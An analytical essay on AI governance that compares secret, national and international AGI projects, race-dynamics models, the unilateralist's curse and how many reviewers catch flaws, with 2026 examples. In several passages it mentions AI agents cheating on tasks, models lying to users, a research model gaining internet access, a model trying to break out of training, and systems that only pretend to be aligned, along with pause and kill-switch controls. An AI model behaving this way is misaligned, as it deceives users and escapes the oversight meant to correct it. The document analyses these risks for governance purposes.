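A concentrated project will probably also be a secret one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, describes how this might happen in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The leaders of a company with AGI would fear a public backlash and faster competitors, so they would hide the system while using it to build better ones. He guessed that, at the time of writing, the public typically learned of a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed.

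In his account, a few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy. Only the company's leaders and some officials from the executive branch would read their reports and decide what to do. Researchers might propose redesigning and retraining the system so that they could monitor its thoughts. This would take time and money and make the system less powerful. Meanwhile, the system would seem to be behaving well, and the few people who could approve the delay would have the most to lose from it.

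Kokotajlo expects even ill-intentioned company leaders to tell the president, because doing so would protect them. If a whistleblower then came forward, a president who already saw the project as vital to beating China would consider the whistleblower a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak.

Staff would have less influence than they do now. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let it lapse. Once AGI can do much of the research, a secret project will need fewer people than Maven did.

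Kokotajlo draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to judge whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, when a few of them met in Berkeley. A bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and the heat from that could make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe checked the calculation and found this extremely unlikely, and the army exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

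Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a secret report dated August 1946, by which time the United States had exploded five nuclear bombs. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could replace it. But they thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis weak.

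The physicists were right, so the case does not show that a small, secret group will misjudge a danger. But they had a great advantage because they could compare two physical quantities. As Kokotajlo points out, nobody has laws that predict which goals a neural network will have after training. American weapon designers did misjudge a nuclear reaction in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the Castle Bravo test. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and its fallout reached inhabited islands. In both cases, a few people accepted a risk on behalf of others who knew nothing about it.

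Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy, because he thought that announcements would make competitors race harder and that good people should get to AGI first. He changed his mind after concluding that competitors were already going about as fast as they could, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also thinks secrecy tends to fail against the adversaries it is meant to stop. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress, but Soviet spies knew about it.

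This is less reassuring about other American companies. They presumably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so they could learn something new from an announcement.

Kokotajlo now recommends a compromise. The public would know what the best systems can do, at least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and the company would publish its argument that the models are safe. Employees could criticise that argument publicly without permission. Terrorists still wouldn't get the weights. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems, but admits that the same tiny group would make the decisions. More people could raise an alarm under his plan, but none would have the authority to stop the project.

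### If more people could build it

Giving more people the technology seems the simplest way to keep a few from having all the power, though each new owner adds a risk of misuse or theft.

Adding participants makes a plot harder to hide, and adding developers likewise makes it more likely that one of them will let a dangerous system fall into the wrong hands. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of doing so. The chance of this happening at least once in a decade is 26% with three developers and 95% with thirty. The real numbers could be much lower, and thirty watchful developers might limit the harm after a theft, but they would find it much harder to prevent the first one.

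Spreading the technology also makes it harder to halt development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can oversee frontier AI because so few companies can afford to build it. Governments would need to watch perhaps the five to ten biggest. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Publishing model weights makes oversight harder, and Belfield acknowledges that a way to train frontier models cheaply or on scattered machines would too.

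This reply is a strong argument against giving everyone the weights, but a much weaker one against letting more people use a model through its developer, inspect it, or vote on what happens to it, because none of these adds another builder. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together in secure facilities. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or country. Other proposals give more detail about who could stop such a project.

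### One trainer and many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and sell access to them.

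So one project would build the foundation models, and many companies would build products on them. The project could stop everyone at the frontier by not training the next model or not sharing it. The companies couldn't stop the project, but they would study its models every day and have a fair chance of noticing something wrong. They would also have a commercial reason to complain if the project started holding models back.

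The weak point is that the project would share its models only because a rule required it to. As a monopoly with no rivals to take its customers, it would lose very little if it stopped sharing, and a government could change the rule in an emergency. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training could also end up in every company's product. The companies might find it if they had the weights, but probably not if they could only send data to the model and receive answers. Giving every company the weights would bring back much of the risk of theft.

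Hadshar and Davidson also mention a reverse arrangement, in which several independent projects build AI but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable system. Someone could defeat this arrangement by training in secret, or by gaining control of the central body and approving only one project.

### A government project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. Most of the weaknesses in the last column follow from the proposals, and she acknowledges some of them.

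| Feature | What people would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report dangerous abilities, and can dissent anonymously | Staff can report only what they notice |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can trigger a brief halt to training | More senior people decide whether it lasts |
| Board oversight | Technical experts vote on whether to take each major step | Politicians appoint the experts |
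| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety work, another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Nobody has a reliable method for the estimate |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists plan for theft, military threats and internal power grabs | The people grabbing power might be its superiors |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a treaty on AI | Rival countries have to accept the checks |
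| Automated research plan | The Board limits what AI systems may do in research | AI could work too fast for people to follow |

The government would build the system, probably with staff drawn from today's companies. Many people could pause it briefly. A junior engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could call a designated colleague, who would halt the run. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, so that the model could not talk them out of halting it. The president could also order a halt. Toyota uses the same principle in its factories, where any worker on the line can stop production.

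Only the Board could approve a long pause or let training resume after one. The technical teams would have to convince the Board, with evidence, that the next step was safe before they began pre-training, after they finished it, before anyone used the model internally, and whenever someone wanted to give the model more access. Approval would need a supermajority, so if a five-member board required four votes, two doubters could block a step. Hastings-Woodhouse suspects that nobody will be able to make a watertight case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

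She wants Congress to give the Board legal authority because earlier experts had so little of it. In 1945, the Interim Committee advised the American president on nuclear matters, including the use of the bomb. Its four scientific advisers were not full members, and the committee did not have to follow their recommendations. In the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, other Manhattan Project scientists objected unsuccessfully to using the bomb against Japan.

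The Board, however, would judge only technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse limits its authority so that it does not become too powerful itself, and she leaves the wider risk of concentrated power out of her proposal. The Board would have little reason to refuse a system that obeys the president perfectly, never tries to escape and passes every test, although someone planning a coup would want exactly such a system. A president could also appoint friendly members or ignore the Board's votes, leaving Congress and the courts to respond.

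The right of every technical worker to halt training has a similar problem. It is valuable while hundreds of people work on the system. If AI agents take over most of the research, far fewer people will be left to notice anything wrong, and the leaders could choose those few for their loyalty.

### A project owned by nine countries and others

The philosopher William MacAskill deals with the risk of a coup more directly. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), he proposes a joint project of mostly democratic countries, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN because people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

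The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban all other frontier training on their territory. Countries outside the project could receive some of the profits and cheap access to its models if they agreed not to train frontier models, and would lose all AI-related trade if they refused. The online discussion of the Intelsat report adds that countries inside a joint project have less reason to develop frontier AI on their own and possibly publish it.

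MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least for a short time, because it would give the project room to slow down. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI is rapidly improving itself. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those that would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner, which is a serious drawback if the extra control turns out not to work.

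The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision. The other eight founders would have 15% of the votes, so all nine together would have 67%, barely enough to pass a major decision without support from other members.

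The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, has weaker checks. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but doesn't require the founders to agree separately. The United States would need only about 15 percentage points more of the vote, from any combination of countries, and could get them from newer members even if most of the founders objected. The treaty also doesn't list starting a larger training run as a major decision, though the project would have to follow a safety policy that needs a two-thirds vote.

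MacAskill would supplement votes with physical and technical controls. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other member countries, and every founding government would have access to kill switches for them. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

He suggests Shamir's secret sharing. The project picks a curve whose shape depends on six numbers, one of which is the secret key, and gives each country one point on the curve. Any six points reveal the curve and therefore the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five countries that conspire learn nothing about it. This is a favourable way to share the decision among many countries, because six must agree to start the system but one government with a kill switch can stop it.

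However, the mathematics protects only a stored copy. To use the model, the project has to unlock it on computers, half of which are on American soil. If American troops seized a data centre while the model was running, they might not need anyone's key. They could also disconnect the kill switch, unless the allies used it first. And a government that wanted concessions could threaten to use the switch to shut down a system that everyone had come to depend on.

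MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept such switches. Forethought's newsletter version mentions a milder alternative, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy its own share if others break the agreement. If each founder owned the chips located in its territory, the United States would keep half the computing power even if all its partners destroyed theirs.

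He still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but has become more hesitant about it since he wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve its own software without dramatic jumps, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If that improvement is faster than he expects, the allies could have very little time to use their switches. Eight governments would have to recognise, perhaps within days, that their partner was about to gain a decisive lead, and at least one would have to be willing to shut down the most valuable machine in the world on suspicion.

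## What competition between developers does to caution

MacAskill wants a single project partly so that it can pause, while Hadshar and Davidson would keep several projects and regulate the competition between them. Both positions depend on how much caution a developer gives up when a competitor is close behind.

People call this pressure to trade caution for speed "race dynamics". Additional builders probably make it worse in many cases, but competitors also copy some of each other's good habits.

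### A race between teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this worry, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

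µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, skill mostly decides the race, because dropping every precaution gains a team only one point. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being careless enough.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

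Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose n teams have all chosen safety s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount d.

- Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e to the team, because it gets s instead of s × (1 − e).
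- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those races it now has an extra chance d of causing a disaster.

The gain is d × s × e/µ and the loss is d/n. These are equal when s = µ/(e × n), so the teams settle at that level of safety, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If µ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

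In the race between two teams, each ends up with a 25% chance of building an AI that works. Each would have had a 50% chance if both had taken complete precautions. Neither team can secure that chance alone, because a team that takes full precautions while its rival doesn't will usually lose.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. These figures follow from the formulas in the paper, with µ at 1:

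| What each team knows about capability | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as it can without being overtaken. Its safety level equals its capability lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

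Extra teams make things worse in every case in the table, but they can help when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

AI developers today are closer to the bottom row than the top one, since they publish scores on the same tests. Kokotajlo's plan for more openness would move them further down. Armstrong and colleagues see a case for keeping capabilities secret when enmity or the importance of skill is high, but they note that secrecy can hinder the trust that would reduce enmity.

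### What the race model leaves out

In the race model, precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, pointed out that developers have some reason to make a system safe so that it works in the real world. For example, an agent that deletes its customers' files will not sell well. This incentive probably covers a lot of everyday safety work, but it does not cover precautions against a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator, which could raise everyone's safety at once and so remove the reason to skip precautions.

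The teams in the race model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers disagree about the risk, and some may be careless because they see little danger. Removing their competitors would not make those developers careful. But others seem to race even though they believe the danger is serious. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

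The model has a single race with one winner, and the losers' systems have no effect. In practice, developers release a new system every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time by copying it, exposing it or refusing to go along with it. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate in situations where strangers wouldn't. But a team that comes second can still release a dangerous system a month later.

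Enmity is also fixed in the model, although merging teams might change it. Hadshar and Davidson worry that China would respond to a merged Western project by speeding up. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect. If five teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two blocs with an enmity of 1, and everyone knows every team's capability, the chance of disaster stays at 67%.

These numbers are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies. The race model does show that sensible teams can all end up taking risks that none of them would have chosen together. In the model, having fewer or friendlier teams would help, as would methods that give reckless teams little advantage.

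### When any one team can launch

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that even teams that care only about the common good, unlike Armstrong's selfish teams, can still do harm. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few would do little harm and released a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed vegetation over large areas.

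Suppose several teams have built an unsafe system, and each team has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If only one team can launch, the chance of a wrong launch is 5%. If N teams can launch and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly launches is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 14% for three teams, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The risk rises with the number of teams even if each is as careful as the single team.

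The chance of at least one wrong launch depends heavily on how independent the teams' errors are. If all ten teams made exactly the same errors, it would stay at 5%. Real teams' errors are presumably neither identical nor fully independent. Suppose all ten use the same safety test, which misses the flaw 3% of the time, and each makes enough mistakes of its own to bring its total chance of error to 5%. The chance of at least one wrong launch is then about 21%.

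Shared errors are still bad overall, because when the common test fails, all ten teams believe the system is safe and none objects. A council that launches only if most of its ten members agree would launch by mistake a few times in a million with independent errors, but at least 3% of the time with the shared test. AI developers hire from the same small group of people and train their models in similar ways, so I expect their technical errors to overlap a lot, though their leaders' optimism probably varies more.

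Someone who knows about the curse can correct for it by considering what it would imply if no one else favoured the step. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stricter each actor should be when steps are as often good as bad and the actors' errors are about as large as the real differences between steps. A lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two actors, the estimate should be above 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, above the typical error itself. They doubt that real people can do this reliably, so they also suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to the law or to a body with authority over the decision. An arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would also bring the risk back to that of a single actor.

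The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten governments can each block a good step, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. For advanced AI, wrongly blocking a step is usually a better mistake than wrongly allowing one, because governments can reconsider a delay but may not be able to undo a launch.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their case for conformity. The objection is fair for ordinary initiatives, since societies have often been wrong to hold back a lone reformer or inventor. It is weaker for steps that could destroy everyone, because nobody would have survived to record one that did.

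The number of teams that can launch a system also grows with time. Today perhaps five companies could build a frontier system, and they might all decide against a particular one. Once others catch up, each of them has to make the right decision too.

### Whether rivals copy good practice

Competition can also push developers towards safety. Forethought's note on merging the Western projects suggests that it gives them reason to look for faults in competitors' systems, to publish safety research so that they look more responsible, and to make safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

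In the discussion under the note, a reader objected that one careless project could harm everyone. Davidson replied that one careful project might instead save everyone. It could leave other companies no excuse for carelessness by finding and sharing a way to align AI, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes systems seek power, or showing that safe practices can be profitable.

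Davidson said the odds were better with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with a single project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. Whether this is right depends on what the other three projects can do. The single project is safe 40% of the time regardless. The five projects are certain to be safe if one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone, and certain not to be if one misaligned AI is enough to ruin everything. Davidson thought the first case applied to current systems and those of the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

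The reader also doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors, and guessed that fewer than 500 people would be able to check a technical argument that a system was aligned. Davidson replied that customers could rely on experts or a public agency, as they do with other products. This works for faults that experts can find. A system that only pretends to be aligned would behave well in everyday use, so customers would have nothing to complain about.

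Companies later released models that plainly lied to users, who complained but kept using them because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against the idea that customer pressure makes developers more careful, and had also become more worried about developers racing each other. Two projects still seemed better to Davidson than one, but also better than six.

In September 2026, a good practice spread quickly from Anthropic to its closest rival, at least as a promise. Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Altman accepted the idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk proposed that competitors review each other's models before release.

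But letting evaluators in barely slows a company down. It would be much stronger evidence if a rival copied a measure that slowed it down a lot, such as a three-month delay.

### How far ahead one group can get

A developer with a long lead can use some of it to work on safety. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that faster American development could reduce racing with China, because it would give the United States more time to slow down later. They are not confident that merging the American companies would produce such a lead. A merger would combine the companies' computing power, but it might add bureaucracy, reduce innovation and lead China to merge its own projects. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

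In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could suddenly leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky expected the gains from self-improvement to stay inside the project, which might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could copy it. Hanson expected developers to trade, imitate and leak improvements, so that the whole AI economy would speed up more or less together. Farming and industry had also made growth much faster without any single farm or factory taking over the world.

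If Yudkowsky is right, the leading team's character matters a great deal, and the number of competitors matters much less once that team pulls ahead. No team would get a decisive lead if Hanson is right, but none would have much time to be careful either.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the company had made roughly two years of progress in one year.

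Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in AI research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Using AI to speed up AI research is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky described, although people still direct it. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of this had changed several times during the work.

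A doubling is still far from a sudden leap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If they are even roughly right, though, most of the individual gains don't carry over to the company's overall progress, which fits Hanson's picture better. thezvi is much more alarmed, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away.

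Hanson also expected AI to accelerate, so speed alone can't settle the disagreement. It depends on whether one developer is improving faster than the rest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic could therefore be pulling ahead. But METR offers two other possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

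Open-weight models have trailed the leading models by about four months on average this year, which suggests Hanson is right. If the leaders had doubled their pace for a year while the followers kept to the old one, a gap of four months' progress at the old pace would have grown to sixteen. Public scores show nothing like that, so the followers have apparently sped up as well.

However, METR's estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released, so the company could be building a lead that public scores don't show. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding the evidence is a sensible precaution in a race, but outsiders then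 have a harder time judging how the competitors are progressing.

### What developers and experts made of the race in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company in a fierce race can evidently stop for eleven days, which is about an eighth of the time by which the best open-weight model trailed the Claude model it had caught up with. We can infer little from this pause about whether OpenAI would stop for six months, or over a theoretical doubt instead of an actual incident.

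Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Competition did not prevent Moonshot from taking this precaution, and the model still led the open-weight rankings in December. But few customers choose a model for its ability to attack networks, and even the reduced version scored far higher than the previous model, which got 33%.

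*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Cheating rates have not yet converged at a high level, as we would expect if competition forced every developer down to the same low standard, or at a low level, as we would expect if they all copied the best practice. Google's two models are also nearly as far apart as any two on the list, even though the company faces the same rivals with both. Competitive pressure therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the priorities or methods behind each model must matter too. Customers also notice cheating, so these rates are better evidence of ordinary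 quality than of precautions nobody pays for.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey had three anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning companies or states rushing to compete and releasing unsafe systems as a result, tied for the highest severity rating, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts who rated this risk gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if everyone carried on as usual, with a catastrophe defined by outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

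With practical and cost-effective countermeasures, the panel's estimate for racing fell to 7%, while its estimate for the concentration of power fell only from 18% to 11%. The panel therefore seems to have thought that racing was easier to fix than concentration, which would be a reason not to accept concentrated power as a way to stop racing. But Saeri and colleagues left the countermeasures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones. The percentages are also opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

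Watching the same developers over several years would provide much better evidence. Evaluators who work inside the companies could record how long each developer tests each model, which warnings it acts on, and how close its nearest rival is at the time. If testing gets shorter when a rival catches up and longer when the rival falls behind, the race model is right about the most important thing, which is that close competition makes developers less cautious. If burdensome precautions spread from one company to the others and stay in place when the race is close, Hadshar and Davidson's hopes are justified. The most informative case would be a leader that finds a serious fault that would take three months to fix when its closest competitor is two months behind.

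## Whether more reviewers catch more of the dangerous errors

People who favour openness expect a crowd to be better than a closed team at finding serious faults. Goertzel and Pitt relied on the programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs "all bugs are shallow". How far that is true depends largely on whether the reviewers make different mistakes.

### Thirty reviewers and one blind spot

If each of n reviewers independently has a probability d of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − d)^n. When d is 0.1, one reviewer misses the flaw 90% of the time, but thirty reviewers all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The argument for more reviewers is attractive because none of them has to be very good.

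But reviewers often learned from the same textbooks, run the same tests or accept the same assumptions. This can give them a shared blind spot, where they all miss an error for the same reason. If there is a 20% chance that the flaw lies in a shared blind spot, the chance that all thirty reviewers miss it rises from about 4% to about 23% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.042).

| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss it, with a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
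|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 5 | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 48% |
| 30 | 4% | 23% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 20% |

Beyond about thirty reviewers, adding more from the same field hardly helps, but replacing some with reviewers from another field does. If fifteen of the thirty come from a different field, which has its own separate 20% chance of a blind spot, the chance that everyone misses the flaw falls to 13%. This is a much larger improvement than adding seventy reviewers from the original field would bring. A very small team gains little from mixing fields. Five reviewers from five different fields would still all miss the flaw 66% of the time, compared with 67% for five from one field.

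In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a related result about voting, known as the jury theorem. If each voter is independently right more often than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent, so voting too helps less when people share a blind spot.

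Finding a flaw differs from voting because one reviewer may be enough. In the example, about three reviewers in thirty would see the flaw. If all thirty then voted on whether the system was safe, the three would lose 27 to 3. A broad process therefore needs some way for a few people to convince the rest, or to stop the project without their agreement. Convincing the rest is fairly easy for people who can demonstrate the flaw, but hard for those who only suspect it.

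### A proof with the wrong attacker

Wei Dai compared MIRI's planned small team with cryptographers, whose published security proofs have sometimes rested on false assumptions, for example about what an attacker can do.

In 2002, for example, Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found a weakness in the encryption of SSH, a standard method of logging in to a remote computer. They proposed small repairs and proved the repaired versions secure. Their proof treated decryption as a single step that takes in a complete encrypted message and returns either the text or an error.

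Real messages arrive in pieces, and SSH encrypted each message's length along with its contents, so the receiving computer had to decrypt the first block to learn how much more data to wait for. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson published a way to exploit this. An attacker copies a block from someone's earlier encrypted message and sends it as the start of a new one. The receiver decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends more data, a little at a time, until the receiver reports an error. The amount sent reveals those 32 bits, and from them the attacker can work out part of the original text.

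The attack recovered 32 bits only about once in 262,000 attempts against the most common SSH program, and each attempt broke the connection, so most users were in little danger. But it also worked in principle against a version that the 2002 paper had proved secure. Checking every line of the proof would not have revealed the mistake, because the steps were correct but the assumptions about the attacker were wrong. In 2010, Paterson and Watson published a new proof that covered a different mode of encryption and allowed for data arriving in pieces.

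Dai's comparison suggests that a small team would be more likely to miss dangerous errors. The SSH proof was public for about seven years in a field that rewards people for finding mistakes. A few colleagues might review a secret project's safety argument for a few months, and they would probably share its assumptions. Dai also considered cryptographic security a simpler and much better understood problem than making advanced AI safe.

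The case is not very reassuring about large groups either. Any cryptographer could read the proof, but more people reading only the proof would probably have missed the same problem. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson found it by looking at how real programs handled incoming data. Similarly, a thousand people could check each step of a company's safety argument for an AI system without questioning its description of what the system can do.

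### Two years of review and 60 hours

Dai cited the public standards process of NIST, the American standards agency, as an example of better scrutiny. In July 2026, a flaw turned up in a design that had been through two years of that process.

HAWK is an experimental digital signature system intended to withstand future quantum computers. Its team included researchers from Leiden and Amsterdam, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK is based, and mostly gave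 it project management advice.

The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could use it in an attack, but nobody had settled whether anyone could do so. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK had seemed to take about 2^64 steps and now takes about 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on July 29, a day after Anthropic published the result.

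This case supports both sides. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years and missed a flaw that someone could find by applying known tools more thoroughly. But HAWK's designers learned of the flaw before anyone depended on HAWK, because the design was public and someone outside the field could try to break it. NIST's process had a similar late success with another proposal, SIKE, which researchers broke in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Their attack relied on a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers knew, so SIKE's reviewers probably shared a gap in their knowledge that people from another branch of mathematics could have filled earlier.

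A second reviewer mattered in the HAWK experiment. Two copies of the model investigated the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work.

Anthropic also had the model work on AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. At first it gave up, writing that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". After a researcher told it to keep going, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. Human reviewers can make the same mistake. They may not try to find flaws in a famous design because they assume others have already examined it.

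Checking the results has become a large part of the work. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on the smallest version to see if it recovers a key. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If outsiders sent a developer a thousand plausible warnings about an AI system, and only ten people could judge them, those people might take a long time to reach the important one.

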